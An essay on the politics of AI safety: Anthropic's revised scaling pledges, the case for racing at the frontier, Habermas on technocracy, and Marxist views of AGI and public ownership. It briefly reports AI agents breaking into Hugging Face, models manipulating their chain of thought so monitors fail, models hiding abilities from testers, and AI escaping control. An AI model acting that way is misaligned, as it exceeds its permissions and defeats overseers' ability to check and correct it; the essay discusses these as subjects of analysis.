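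But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so withholding a dangerous model that customers loved would be a harder test. Nick Couldry, in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), doubts that companies would show the same restraint under greater pressure, such as just before a share sale. Withholding a model from customers also doesn't stop a company from using it internally, where it could help build its successor.

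### Anthropic and the promise to pause

In a footnote to its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said that other companies having dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The May 2025 version still included a promise to pause training, but in a different footnote Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without comparable ones.

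In February 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to keep risk acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company would find the strictest safeguards very hard to achieve. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

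Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead or if every competitor near the frontier has strong safety measures. If Anthropic were six months ahead and needed nine months to make a model safe, it would delay at first, but the promise would lapse once the lead was gone, before the work was finished. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, the situation that worries many people most.

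Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took the change as proof of hypocrisy. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, had already responded to such complaints in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but admitted that readers could easily have taken it as a binding promise.

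A company that withdraws a promise it expects to break becomes less hypocritical but moves further from its ideal. Hypocrisy is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a company that never promised anything would score perfectly.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and campaigning group, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They say Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened" its pledges, and "is not a safe AI company".

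"Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained, but it better fits a change made in May 2025. That month, Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards and also narrowed them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The policy's log records the change, but few members of the public would have read it. On the other hand, if Anthropic uses safety to attract investors, it hasn't hidden the danger from them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

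The signers have very different ideals. They include Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Nate Soares, who runs the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded; Émile Torres, who helped coin "TESCREAL"; Guillaume Verdon, a leading effective accelerationist; and Baburam Bhattarai, who helped lead a Maoist insurgency before becoming prime minister of Nepal. They can all agree that Anthropic breaks its word, because people don't need to share ideals to point out hypocrisy. They probably wouldn't agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and the statement contains no answer. It also doesn't address an immanent critic's question, whether any company racing to build superintelligence could be safe.

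### The case for staying at the frontier

The companies' main defence is that careful developers have to stay at the frontier or leave it to careless ones. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research.

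The invented numbers in the table help show what must be true for this argument to work. They give the risk of catastrophe for each combination of choices by one careful company and one careless rival.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company pauses | 2% | 22% |
| Careful company continues | 8% | 20% |

If the risk is 22 percent when only the rival continues and 20 percent when both companies do, the careful company lowers the risk by continuing, so the defence works. But if a pause would have lowered the risk to 18 percent, perhaps because the rival would have felt less pressure to hurry, the careful company should have paused. The defence therefore depends on whether the company's presence does more to make others careful or to speed them up.

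The evidence is mixed. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its own, which is what it means by a "race to the top". But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that this trend had reversed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually abandoned bans on military uses of their AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

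The argument has also created competitors. In 2015 Altman told Elon Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and they helped found OpenAI. In 2021 seven people left OpenAI, mainly because they didn't trust it to be careful enough, and founded Anthropic. Each group wanted a safer developer at the frontier, and each added a competitor to the race that now makes it so hard to be cautious. This looks much more like an immanent contradiction than a broken promise does, because the founders could have been sincere and still produced it. To confirm it, a critic would need evidence that the race would have been slower without them. Google might have developed AI more slowly alone, but China might have pushed ahead anyway.

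In its 2025 footnote, Anthropic argued instead that it would add little to the risk if a rival was already being reckless. This argument is much weaker, because ten companies that each add one percentage point of risk can all call their share small, even though together they add ten points.

### Costly or impossible?

AI companies can still take some safety measures despite competition. Anthropic says it introduced its stricter safeguards at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI could afford to shelve a model. But the most demanding safeguards require more than money. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community, so a company couldn't achieve it alone even if it gave up all its profits.

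Marx describes a similar problem in *Capital*. In 1863, 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Wedgwood, petitioned for a law on child labour. The owners said that they deplored the children's long hours, but that competition prevented any of them from shortening the hours alone and they couldn't fix this by agreement among themselves. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the next year. No firm could have achieved the ideal alone, but the law made it achievable, at a cost, while the owners remained capitalists.

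Anthropic now makes much the same request. It says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. This concedes a good deal to an immanent critic, because it implies that Anthropic can't fully realise its ideal while the industry stays as it is.

Couldry goes further, saying that misalignment with human life is inevitable when companies develop such powerful computing almost exclusively for economic ends. The example of the potteries is evidence against "inevitable". To defend the word, Couldry would have to show that AI companies can block or evade any law strict enough to work. They might be able to, because an inspector can count the hours a child works more easily than she can find out what a model will do, and a government that wants to stay ahead of China may not want strict rules.

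Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* judges Amodei by his own forecast. He proposed starting with transparency laws and adding binding rules later, once there was evidence to support them. If powerful AI is one or two years away, there may not be time for the second step. This objection doesn't depend on whether the forecast is right, since it concerns only whether Amodei's proposals fit his beliefs. He has since asked for faster action, though still not for a halt.

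### People who hold the ideals against the companies

A critic who shows that Anthropic can't live up to its ideals hasn't shown that AI safety can't. Nolan reports that more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the share sale and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". These people want the practice to change because they accept the ideal, so evidence that no company can be safe by itself supports their case.

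Safety researchers who work for AI companies can also speed up the race between those companies. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about AI safety, published a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT helpful and polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success greatly intensified the race. Whether this defeats the researchers' purpose depends on how companies use each new method. If a method leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back, the researchers would have to weigh the model's added safety against the faster race.

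Campaigners for a ban don't have that problem, because they have no product. But many of them warn against concentrated power, and a worldwide ban would need an authority strong enough to enforce it against governments as well as companies. They would have to say who would inspect the data centres and who could overrule the inspectors.

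## Does alignment turn political questions into expert ones?

Who may inspect a data centre, and who may overrule the inspector, are questions about power. AI researchers know far more than most people about what happens inside a data centre, but this gives them no special right to decide who should be in charge of it. When a subject is highly technical, people may easily leave political decisions to experts without noticing that the decisions are political. Jürgen Habermas built a theory of ideology on this worry in his 1968 essay "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", written for Herbert Marcuse's seventieth birthday.

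### Habermas's answer to Marcuse

Marcuse thought that technology was never neutral. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* quotes him calling it "always a historical-social project" that contains what a society's ruling interests "intend to do with men and things". An assembly line, for example, makes cars but also lets managers set the pace of work, and workers who took over the factory would inherit that arrangement. Marcuse therefore thought a free society might need a new kind of science.

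Habermas shared the worry but rejected a new science as the remedy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that he distinguished two kinds of action, neither of which can replace the other. In work, or purposive-rational action, people look for effective means to a goal. In interaction, they try to agree on norms that all of them will accept as binding. In 1965 the English city of Liverpool flooded the Welsh village of Capel Celyn to make a reservoir. Engineers could calculate how high the dam had to be, but not whether the villagers ought to lose their homes for Liverpool's water. A new science of dams wouldn't have answered that question either, because Liverpool and the villagers needed a fair way to argue about it.

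Habermas calls questions about means "technical" and questions about norms "practical", though "political" is closer in ordinary English to what he means by "practical". His publisher's summary of *Technology and Science as »Ideology«* (1968) quotes him as wanting technical power to be "brought back under the consensus of acting and negotiating citizens".

### How technical progress justifies power

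In his 1968 lecture *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*, Habermas argues that nineteenth-century capitalists could say markets were fair because everyone exchanged equal values freely. That justification no longer worked once governments began managing the economy to prevent crises, since the results now depended on what governments did. Governments instead promised growth, secure jobs and welfare. Politics came to consist mostly of avoiding breakdowns, which looks like a technical task that public discussion can only disturb.

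Citizens still need some reason to accept their exclusion, and according to Habermas, technology provides it. Economic growth depends on technical progress, which seems to follow its own logic, so governments seem to have no choice about what to do, and voters are left to choose between rival teams of administrators.

The argument's epistemic charge is that people are wrong to think progress leaves no choice, because social interests still determine its direction and speed. Habermas calls this outlook "false consciousness". The functional charge is that this outlook keeps private ownership and the distribution of wealth out of public debate.

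Either charge could be true without the other. People might wrongly believe that setting interest rates is a purely technical matter in a country where parliament sets them. Or a government might hand the decision to a central bank while admitting that the decision is political, and voters would lose power without being deluded.

Habermas also saw why technocratic ideology is hard to criticise. Immanent critics could hold capitalism to the older ideology's promise of free and equal exchange, but the technocratic one contains no picture of a good life, only a promise that things will keep working. His functional claim is less secure. He says that the system requires politically passive citizens and explains how technology makes them accept that role, but Elster would ask how the system's need for passive citizens helps to produce them.

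### Three ways to combine experts and politics

*Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager, 2007) traces three models of expertise to an essay Habermas wrote in 1963. The table applies them to the release of a dangerous AI model.

| Model | Relation between experts and politicians | Releasing a dangerous AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Decisionist | Politicians choose the goals and experts find the means | Ministers set an acceptable risk and testers report whether the model is below it |
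| Technocratic | Experts work out what must be done and politicians carry it out | Testers declare the model safe and ministers approve the release |
| Pragmatist | Experts, politicians and the public revise goals and means together | Testers explain what each safeguard would cost, the public debates it, and ministers may ask for different tests |

Max Weber, the source of the decisionist model, thought that science couldn't justify a choice of values. Sokolovska, Fecher and Wagner explain in *Communication on the Science-Policy Interface* (2019) that he wanted scientists to supply facts and stay out of such choices. Habermas objected that this treats values as fixed preferences that no argument could change. He favoured the pragmatist model because people often change their goals when they learn what the means involve. For example, someone who wants AI to refuse all dangerous questions about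 viruses might change their mind after learning that it would refuse doctors too.

Sager compared how Swiss cantons tried to prevent alcohol abuse. The best arrangement overall had dominant administrators with close ties to scientists. This is some evidence that fairly technocratic government can work well. But almost everyone agrees that alcoholism is bad, whereas people disagree about whether anybody should build AGI.

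### The political questions in alignment

A model can be aligned with its designers and users and still pursue goals that other people dislike. If a landlord asks a model to find grounds for evicting his tenants, a perfectly aligned model might do so very well. Researchers can measure how reliably it follows the landlord's instructions, but whether it should follow them is a political question about tenants' rights.

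Many alignment researchers know that choosing an AI's values is not a purely technical question. In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, divided alignment into a technical problem of getting values into a machine and a normative problem of choosing them. He argued that people who disagree about morality need fair principles they could all accept. This is a good answer to the charge that the field confuses facts with values, but a critic can still object that philosophers are unelected experts too.

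Facial recognition shows how solving a technical problem can obscure a political one. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* describes a well-known set of test photographs in which 70 percent of the faces were male and 80 percent were white. Engineers can add more faces and make the software more accurate for Black people. But if the police then use it to watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the people it now recognises correctly may be worse off. An engineer may be right that she has removed the bias from the software, but that doesn't show that the police should have it.

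Acceptable risk raises a similar problem. Testers can estimate, however uncertainly, that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, but this technical finding doesn't show that 1 percent is low enough. People who get none of the profits may reasonably want a lower limit than the shareholders do.

The 2023 essay *Governance of superintelligence*, by OpenAI founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, is close to what Habermas described. They wrote that superintelligence was "inherently part of the technological path we are on" and that stopping it would require something like global surveillance. They wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but they had largely ruled out the choice not to build superintelligence.

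A Marxist version of the charge, current by 2024, held that a few companies and governments control AI, and that talk of a runaway technology hides them. The political theorist Langdon Winner had written in the 1970s that "behind modernization are always the modernizers". On the Marxist view, the real alignment problem is that the few people who control AI don't share everyone else's interests.

This is a fair point about who decides to build AI. But a company can control whether it trains a model without being able to control what the model does, as OpenAI learned when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The charge also doesn't fit some warnings well. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and said that decisions about such risks must not be left to "unelected tech leaders".

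### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September 2026 proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies would give outsiders knowledge that only employees have now. Learning that a model is dangerous would not by itself give them the power to stop it.

Sokolovska and colleagues describe an older system of policy advice, the "red book" model, in which scientists assess a risk and policymakers then decide what to do about it. At an AI company, internal evaluators would assess the risk. If the company's managers then decide what to do about it, nobody who answers to voters takes part in either step.

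Other industries have tried both public and private arrangements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a public agency that Congress can question and reform, stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants and can order a reactor to shut down. The Federal Aviation Administration, by contrast, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people, Congress tightened the rules in 2020.

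Evaluators from outside the company would be more independent than Boeing's employees were. Amodei also asked governments to require other leading companies to accept such evaluators, and a legislature would have to debate that law. A critic who calls the plan technocratic should therefore look at its terms, especially who appoints the evaluators, who reads their reports and whether a public body can act on them. The charge is strong if evaluators report only to the company that let them in, but much weaker if they report to a regulator with the power to stop a release.

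### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal is a large change from their 2023 essay because it treats superintelligence as something people can decide against.

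They need some way to measure how capable a model is. A week earlier, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely options.

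The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for "loss", the logarithm of perplexity, on internal code that the company keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under the plan from Pachocki, the chief scientist, labs wouldn't cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone.

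Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He pointed out that each lab tests its models on its own code, so the labs' scores aren't comparable. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for high-scoring answers. He wrote that this "may be a more dangerous path". A limit based on loss alone would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 as equals, because both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability.

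Kaplan's objections are technical, and anyone who wants a limit that works needs to consider them. But even with a perfect measure of ability, people would still have to decide where to put the limit, just as they have to set the speed limit outside a school even though cars have speedometers. The Rupture Brief notes that Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, whereas Kaplan's reply raises the idea of evaluators inside the labs. As OpenAI describes the plan, the companies would choose the limit, measure their own progress towards it and decide when their monitoring was good enough to go past it.

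This is the best recent evidence for Habermas's charge, although OpenAI's plan is only a proposal and governments could still take it over. Blaming the companies for proposing a limit would also be odd, since they could have proposed none. The more reasonable complaint is that a limit expressed as a loss of 0.76 is very hard for the public to discuss, whereas most people have an opinion about whether a machine should be able to design a virus.

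### Some questions really are technical

Passengers don't vote on how thick an aircraft's wing should be, and they would be less safe if they did. Whether a model hides its abilities from testers is a similar question, because the answer doesn't depend on what a majority believes.

Aviation also includes a political choice that few people notice. Regulators generally require that any failure likely to destroy an airliner be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets that standard, but the number depends on how much safety people want and what they will pay for it. It causes little controversy because passengers and airlines both want very safe aircraft, and anyone who disagrees can choose not to fly. People who don't want to share the risks of AI can't opt out in a similar way, so they have a stronger claim to help decide how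 much risk is acceptable.

Democratic control of AI also depends on alignment succeeding. Suppose voters decide that no AI system may help a government spy on its opponents. Their decision will have little effect if developers can't make their models follow it. Without research on this problem, voters might have no power over AI at all, and the people doing that research aren't taking power away from them.

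Hoppe (1999), in *Policy analysis, science and politics*, describes a more common expert error, in which policy analysts who claimed to follow neutral procedures introduced politically biased assumptions "in the guise of 'technicalities'". For example, a cost-benefit study of a new AI model might count this year's expected profits but leave out the resulting job losses. The remedy is to state such assumptions where others can challenge them.

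### Asking the public

AI companies have tried to let the public choose some of the values that models follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which they asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution and trained a small model to follow it. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on being accessible to disabled people. The model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's rules and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

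The experiment shows that ordinary people can contribute useful rules, but also that requiring agreement can exclude political disputes. The participants' votes divided them into two groups, and a suggestion needed support from both. Proposals that AI should prioritise marginalised communities, or individual liberty over collective welfare, were therefore left out of the constitution. Anthropic had a practical reason for this, since a model can't easily follow contradictory rules. But parliaments exist largely to decide questions on which people remain divided. Anthropic also chose the question, so participants could say how a chatbot should behave but not whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one.

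Some campaigners ask that larger question. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". These conditions match Habermas's distinction almost exactly, since scientists would judge whether it was safe and the public would judge whether to go ahead. The statement didn't specify how to measure public support, and an opinion poll would be a poor substitute for the kind of discussion Habermas wanted.

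Other proposals would give the decision to governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing power used to train AI and legally prohibit dangerous research. The limits would again be numbers that few citizens understand, but governments would have to negotiate and defend them. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they were asking for the ability to pause, not for a pause itself.

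In November 2026 political leaders also claimed authority over AI. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

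These calls count against the idea that fear of AI makes politicians leave everything to experts. But control by a company's directors would also satisfy the demand that "humans must keep control". Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Governments usually negotiate such principles in private, so Parliament may have to wait for its own debate.

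### What would count as depoliticisation?

A critic who says that alignment depoliticises AI has to name a decision that elected bodies used to make, or were about to make, and show that it moved elsewhere. Hoppe, for example, wrote in 1999 that power in Europe was leaking from national governments to networks of interest groups and experts.

AI is a harder case for the critic because companies made most of the important decisions from the start. If a company moves a decision from its chief executive to an outside evaluator, voters lose no control over it, because they had none. The critic would need to show that voters would have gained some control if people hadn't regarded the matter as technical.

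California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. An elected legislature thus allowed companies to decide how much danger was acceptable. Legislators might have done so because they thought only engineers could choose a threshold, which would support Habermas. They might also have given in to lobbying or lacked the votes for a stricter law. Records of the hearings could help distinguish these explanations.

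The clearest recent attempt to take AI decisions away from elected bodies came from opponents of safety rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors, campaigned to stop American states from regulating AI. Meanwhile, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the Trump administration as taking an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. That role gives more power to people who answer to voters, but the public has little to discuss if officials approve models in private.

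Researchers could test Habermas's mechanism by describing the same decision to two groups. They would tell one group that a panel must choose a maximum loss score, and the other that it must choose how high a risk of disaster to allow. Each group would then say whether experts or elected representatives should decide. If the first group was much more willing to leave the decision to experts, technical language would be making a political question look like an expert one, as Habermas feared. If both groups gave similar answers, critics would need another explanation for why voters have so little say over AI.

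## Which Marxists welcome AGI or take its dangers seriously?

Socialists who want voters to control AI disagree about what voters should do with it. Some would use it to abolish most work. Others would forbid companies to build the most powerful systems, because they think the warnings of extinction may be right. Marx gives some support to both, since he admired what machines could produce and hated how factory owners used them. (Several of the people below are socialists who might not call themselves Marxists.)

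### Full automation as a demand

Left accelerationists want to speed up technological progress and end capitalists' control of it. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams set out this programme in a 2013 manifesto and then in *Inventing the Future* (2015). Like the effective accelerationists, they drew on the philosopher Nick Land, but they want to replace capitalism, which Land wanted to intensify.

Srnicek and Williams make four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income for everyone, and an end to the belief that people have to earn their living by hard work. The demands support one another. Suppose a cleaner costs £10 an hour and a cleaning robot costs £12, so the employer keeps the cleaner. If a basic income lets people refuse unpleasant jobs and nobody will clean for less than £15, the employer buys the robot, and the former cleaner can live without the job. They therefore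 think automation needs a political push, because low wages would otherwise slow it down.

Aaron Bastani, co-founder of the British left-wing outlet Novara Media, is more confident that technology is already moving this way. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he argues that a song costs money to record but almost nothing to copy, so competition would push its price towards zero and the record company couldn't pay for the recording. Companies therefore use copyright, patents and monopolies to keep plentiful things scarce. Bastani expected labour, energy, food and medicine to become plentiful too, and he wanted society to provide housing, transport, health care and education free to everyone.

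AI fits this pattern only partly. Copying a finished model is nearly free, but every answer uses chips and electricity. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, thinks the business can't last in its present form. In *Can we escape AI slavery?* (2026), he writes that the costs of language models rise exponentially while subscription revenues rise roughly linearly.

### Who would own the robots?

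The usual Marxist objection is that automation benefits whoever owns the machines. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week for a company, and new software lets them do twice as much in an hour. They could all work 20 hours a week for the same pay. But the owner could instead dismiss 50 of them, keep their wages as profit, and then undercut any rival who had chosen the shorter week.

Some owners expect much the same. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely 2024) quotes Sam Altman's 2021 prediction that "even more power will shift from labor to capital" and that most people will end up worse off unless public policy adapts. In a This Is Hell! interview of the same title, Lovely pointed out that OpenAI had promised its nonprofit everything above a 100-fold return to investors, but that nobody could make it share the money with the world. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

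Srnicek, Williams and Bastani know that ownership matters, so they make political demands instead of waiting for better machines. Timing is a harder problem for them. Workers won shorter hours partly by threatening to strike, and a strike hurts an employer only if he needs the workers. If AGI could do every job, workers would lose that power just when they most needed it. They would still have their votes, but left accelerationists would be wise to win public ownership before full automation.

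A change of ownership may not be enough either. *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* says that early readers of Marx treated the politics of technology as a simple question of property rights. If Marcuse was right that rulers' interests shape the machines themselves, the new owners would also have to redesign them.

Since 2025 both Srnicek and Bastani have given a good deal of attention to who controls AI. Srnicek's *Silicon Empires* (2025) is about the struggle over AI's future among technology companies and between the United States and China. In 2026 Bastani interviewed the journalist Karen Hao for Novara Media's *AI Billionaires Want to Control Every Aspect of Your Life*. In its introduction, Novara mentions fear and anger about jobs, resources and the "reckless behaviour" of AI's billionaire founders.

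Bastani still wants an economy of automated abundance. So does a candidate for governor of California who debated him in London. In IAI's *We need a new American Dream for the age of AI*, the candidate says that they share many premises but reach different conclusions. Morley (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly sees real potential in the technology and argues that capitalism is what enslaves us to the machine.

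### "Capitalism versus humanity"

Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* distinguishes Prometheans, who want boundless progress in AI, from debunkers, who think AI is pure hype, with many people in between. Lovely is hard to place on this scale because he takes AI's potential power as seriously as any Promethean and fears it for that reason. His January 2024 cover story for Jacobin tried to make the risk of extinction a socialist concern.

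He begins with people who don't mind the prospect. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told him that consciousness "can go on without meat humans". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio answered that such people were "playing dice with humanity's future".

Lovely then explains why companies keep taking the risk. A compliant AGI would be the perfect worker because it would never need a break. AI safety researchers think the same inhuman abilities would make it deadly if it didn't comply. The company that built it would collect much of the gain and leave most of the risk to everyone else.

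His best example is Google. Alarmed by OpenAI's success, it declared a "code red" and rushed out its chatbot Bard in 2023 over the objections of employees, who had called it "a pathological liar". DeepMind's founders had worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away in 2017. Google raised their pay, and they stayed. Lovely adds that, of the many people who came to fear extinction from AI, those who founded companies to build it were unusually ambitious and willing to gamble. This self-selection would put reckless people in charge even if profit never changed anyone's mind.

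Lovely also answers the charge that the industry promotes the fear. Nearly 700 people signed the 2023 statement on extinction, most of them academics. Only one signatory ran a publicly traded company, and nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM signed. This is good evidence that the largest technology companies weren't behind the statement, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose heads did sign it. Lovely finds it more plausible, as the researcher Deborah Raji suggested to him, that if companies have to be the villain, they would prefer to be blamed for something abstract and distant.

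A genetic critic could point out that Lovely received a grant for other journalism from a fund linked to effective altruism. He disclosed the grant, and his argument about Google depends on events that other people reported.

Lovely concludes that the conflict is between "capitalism" and "humanity". In Jacobin's review of his 2026 book, *Obsolete*, he says that a tiny group of people with enormous resources is trying "to render us obsolete". Bastani would call the end of necessary work good news if everyone owned the machines. Lovely worries more deeply that people who no longer have to work may no longer be in charge.

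### What Couldry thinks the disease is

Nick Couldry, a British sociologist, wrote in Jacobin on 12 November 2026 that the fears people voiced in September "were not hype". He draws two dangers from a 6 September blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Models may soon improve themselves, so that people lose control over where AI is heading, and companies are losing the ability to check the models they already have. OpenAI had relied on reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Pachocki reported that this was becoming less dependable as models got better at manipulating their own reasoning.

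Couldry thinks this is reason enough to stop developing such models. Pachocki called self-improvement "the only way to remain at the AI frontier" and proposed only to pace it. Couldry treats this reasoning as a symptom of capitalism. A company that can't tell whether its product is safe keeps making it more powerful, because otherwise a rival will overtake it.

Couldry sees extinction as only the most dramatic way commercial AI preys on people. To train their models, companies have also taken almost everything people have written or made. According to the publisher's description of *Predatory AI* (Couldry, 2026), people who depend on these products also give corporations power over the human mind.

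Couldry's diagnosis covers more than capitalism, however. The "economic ends" he blames include corporate profit, but also national competition and abstract efficiency, which Soviet planners pursued too. Pachocki might also want OpenAI to stay at the frontier because he thinks its rivals are less careful. Couldry would need evidence about OpenAI's decisions to show that profit was the main reason.

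### How competition could raise the risk

Lovely and Couldry make the same basic argument. A company that does more safety work than its rivals releases its models later and has a harder time attracting investors, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders. Each company therefore does less safety work than would be best for everyone, and its models are more likely to escape control.

The last step of the argument assumes that AI can escape human control. If it can't, careless companies will make bad products and harm people in familiar ways, but they won't cause a takeover. Anyone who accepts the whole argument is therefore relying on AI safety researchers' claims about the technology, and can't also dismiss those claims as ideology.

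Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) classes fair energy costs and payment for publishers as problems of capitalist incentives. The distinction is useful, but loss of control is both a technological problem and a capitalism problem, because engineers have to find out how to control a model and incentives affect how much time they have to do it.

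Google had built capable chatbots before ChatGPT appeared but had kept them from the general public. Its shareholders wanted profit both before and after ChatGPT's release, and the main change was that Google now had a serious rival. The Bard episode is therefore better evidence that competition makes companies careless than that private ownership does. Marxists can reply that capitalism always produces competition sooner or later, but rival states compete too.

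In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was part of a secret weapons programme that the Soviet government had promised by treaty not to have. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secrecy kept victims from learning why they were ill. The state ran the programme because it wanted weapons its rivals might have, and neither this accident nor Chernobyl was caused by cutting corners for shareholders. A government that raced to build AGI for military reasons could be just as secretive.

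### Would public ownership be safer?

Bernie Sanders, a US senator who calls himself a democratic socialist, has proposed public ownership as well as a ban. In June 2026 he introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would use the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. A 5 percent dividend on $7 trillion would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per American. That resembles the basic income Srnicek and Williams want, but it is too little to live on.

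Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, object that a government with shares in AI companies would want their value to rise. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and they say this has made the Norwegian government slower to act on climate change.

An example with invented numbers shows when the objection holds. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion could delay a model at a cost of $100 billion. The delay would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would cost society $20 trillion, including the company's entire value.

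| Who decides | Cost of delay | Expected loss avoided | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private shareholders | $100 billion | $20 billion | Release |
| A public fund that owns half and counts only its shares | $50 billion | $10 billion | Release |
| A public body that counts harm to everyone | $100 billion | $200 billion | Delay |

The public fund makes the same choice as the private shareholders because it takes half of their gains and losses. Public ownership makes AI safer only if the people who vote the shares have to consider everyone's interests, and keep doing so after voters have come to rely on the dividend. Under Sanders's bill, the commission must act in the public interest, but the president would nominate its members, and a president who wanted to beat China might choose people who shared that goal.

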